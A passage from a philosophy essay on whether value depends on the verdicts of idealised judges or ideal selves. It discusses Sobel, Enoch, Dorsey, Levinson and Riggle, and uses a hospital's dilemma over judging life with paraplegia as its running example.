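He also doubts that anyone designed these theories to produce convenient answers. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and someone who wanted to rig the result would have chosen a more predictable procedure. He doesn't accept that only a person's actual desires are close enough to her to determine what is good for her. Visitors to a town happily ask local people with similar tastes where to eat, and they don't feel that the desires they form after hearing the answer belong to somebody else.

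Enoch did not give up the challenge, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

I think Sobel's reply justifies choosing judges for their information and experience. It is a reason to make sure judges know what paraplegia is like, so it favours the panel that voted yes by four to two. It supports the reasoning test only if poor reasoners have a distorted picture of the two lives. That may be true here, since some of them may have thought they were being asked whether their lives are worth living.

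Sobel's reply helps less with impartiality, because he restricts his argument to what is good for a particular person, though he believes it extends to her reasons for action. The intensive-care rule sets one patient's good against another's. A judge could know exactly what each outcome would be like for both patients and still not know whose claim was stronger. Sobel also accepts that he has not answered the objections, including some of his own, that nobody could have full information about every life.

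Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in theories that base a person's good on her attitudes. He argues that the central idea of these theories requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose. If he is right about the different roles, a reason for one kind of idealisation may not be a reason for another. Telling a man what a job is like, for instance, improves his attitudes in a different way from helping him to stop wanting two incompatible things.

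### Becoming your own judge

If what you should value depends on what you yourself would value under better conditions, someone has to choose those conditions, even though no one has to choose a panel of judges. A critic sympathetic to this view has described three problems with choosing the conditions.

The first problem is circularity. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no false statements or bad logic. If her ideal self has read it, she should value only her own interests, and if not, she should go on valuing other people's. She now considers the novel brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her the truth.

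If she lets her present opinion decide, her opinion about how to improve herself could never be mistaken. She could ask what her ideal self would decide, but she needs to know whether that self has read the novel. The egoist who had read it and the altruist who had avoided it would each be glad of how she came to be as she is. Asking her ideal self is like asking a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

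A defender might say that an ideal self would have full information and so would have read everything, but it might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it all. Suppose this being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light between tiny mirrors, for reasons no human could follow, and says that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The actual woman can't tell whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything she cares about.

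The second problem is indeterminacy. Suppose a man wants his colleague to fail and wishes he didn't want this. Most theorists would remove the spiteful desire from his ideal self, but both are desires, and it is not obvious why a desire about a desire should take priority. He may also end up with different values depending on which books he reads first.

One response is to tolerate some vagueness, as people do when they call someone bald without knowing exactly how many hairs a bald person can have. Perhaps the man's possible ideal selves disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. Their agreement would be enough to show that these things are mistakes for him. I find this response convincing, though it helps least with close questions, which are the ones people most want a judge to settle.

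The third problem is passivity. Suppose that something is good if you would believe it good with full information, and that you now have full information but haven't decided whether pleasure is good. On this theory, pleasure is good if you believe it is, which doesn't help you decide. At some point you have to make up your own mind, and no better-informed judge can do it for you. The problem is less serious if the theory appeals to desires, because a person can find that she wants something without first deciding to. But she can still ask whether to accept the result. A man who learned that his ideal self would be a cruel tyrant might reasonably refuse to follow its advice.

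These problems are less damaging on the evidential reading. Whether the novel corrupts or enlightens people doesn't depend on what any version of the reader thinks, although she may never find out the answer.

### Why anyone should care what the judges like

Even if everyone agreed on who the best judges were, an ordinary person could ask why their preferences should matter to her. Jerrold Levinson raised this question about Hume's true judges in his 2002 article "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem". If someone enjoys her records, it isn't obvious why she should want to exchange them for the ones a more refined listener enjoys.

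*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) describes Levinson's view that a work's artistic value is its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, which are works that have stood the test of time. Levinson prefers to think that these critics track artistic value rather than create it. On this account, the ordinary listener should care about the critics' preferences because the critics can guide her to better experiences than the ones she has now.

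The test of time lets Levinson identify critics without relying on whether they share his taste. But the test is imperfect. Books survive partly because schools teach them and publishers reprint them, and the people who chose them had their own tastes. Even an imperfect test like this is hard to find in ethics, since a moral rule can last for centuries because it suits the people in power.

In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) questions whether people should try to become like ideal critics. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic called Oscar offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but worries he would lose his attachment to the things he loves, much as someone who moves away may lose close friends.

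Levinson worried that people with perfect taste would all have the same preferences. One of his suggestions was that they could still choose freely between equally good works. Riggle is not convinced that uniqueness is what matters. He would be happy to discover that thousands of people shared his taste, and he doubts that wanting to be different is a good reason for choosing Brahms over Schubert. He is troubled instead by the loss of things that Oliver loves. He quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home and did not envy Italians their skies.

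This distinction also matters for paraplegia. Suppose experienced judges convince a woman who loves mountain climbing that life in a wheelchair could be just as good for her. That is useful to know, especially if she is injured one day. But the judges have not given her a reason to be indifferent between continuing to climb and finding new things to love.

### Requiring a verdict to survive several panels

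One remedy is to vary the criteria and keep only the verdicts that hold under every reasonable choice. The nine candidates' verdict on paraplegia doesn't hold, because requiring experience reverses it. Suppose the manager then asks whether constant severe pain is worse than being unable to walk. The answer is yes by 6 to 0 if he requires reasoning skill, by 5 to 1 if he requires experience, and by 3 to 0 if he requires both. He can report that verdict without having to defend choosing one of these panels over the others.

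But these panels are less independent than they look, because the three people with both qualifications sit on all of them. If those three agree, they have half the votes on each of the two larger panels and need only one more for a majority. The manager would do better to compare the three separate groups. In this example a majority of each group says yes, and that is harder to achieve than a majority on each panel. It still would not reveal a prejudice that all nine people shared.

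He also has to decide which criteria to vary. If he included a panel of people chosen for their race or their height, the panels would agree on hardly any verdict. Rawls's defence gives him a reason to leave such panels out. But somebody who thinks that faith helps people to know right from wrong will want a panel of believers, and the manager can't reject it without taking a side. The remedy makes the result depend less on a single choice of judges, but it leaves many disputed questions unanswered, including the one about paraplegia with which he began.

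### Letting people choose their own judges

The manager could instead leave the choice to each person. This works well for advice about one's own life. A newly injured climber may learn more from another injured climber than from a representative panel of patients, just as Sobel's visitors ask local people who share their tastes. Connie Rosati has proposed a similar theory, which Sobel describes as based on the desires a person would have under conditions that the person finds authoritative, at least when sober and aware. This makes it harder for the person to complain that someone else has imposed a standard on them.

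If a person chooses her own judges, they may be unable to correct her. A man with cruel views can choose judges who share them, and if his choice is final, nobody can tell him that he chose badly. A hospital also can't let each patient choose the judges who will decide whether he gets the last intensive-care bed. So this remedy suits questions about a person's own good much better than conflicts between people.

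### Accepting more than one answer

A constitutive theorist who thinks that neither group is more suitable can also say that life with paraplegia is worse relative to good reasoners and about as good relative to people who have lived both ways.

She then has to give up the natural idea that the two groups disagree. If each group reports what is true by its own standard, their claims are as compatible as saying that it is noon in London and seven in the morning in New York. Yet when the professor says that life with paraplegia is worse and the builder says that it isn't, each seems to think the other is mistaken.

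On the evidential reading, at most one of the answers is right, so accepting both means leaving the question open. The manager might do this by reporting a range. If one group values life with paraplegia at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, he can check whether a decision would be the same at both figures. If so, he doesn't need to choose between the groups. Otherwise, the hospital has to decide which judges to follow, and it should tell patients that it made this choice and why.
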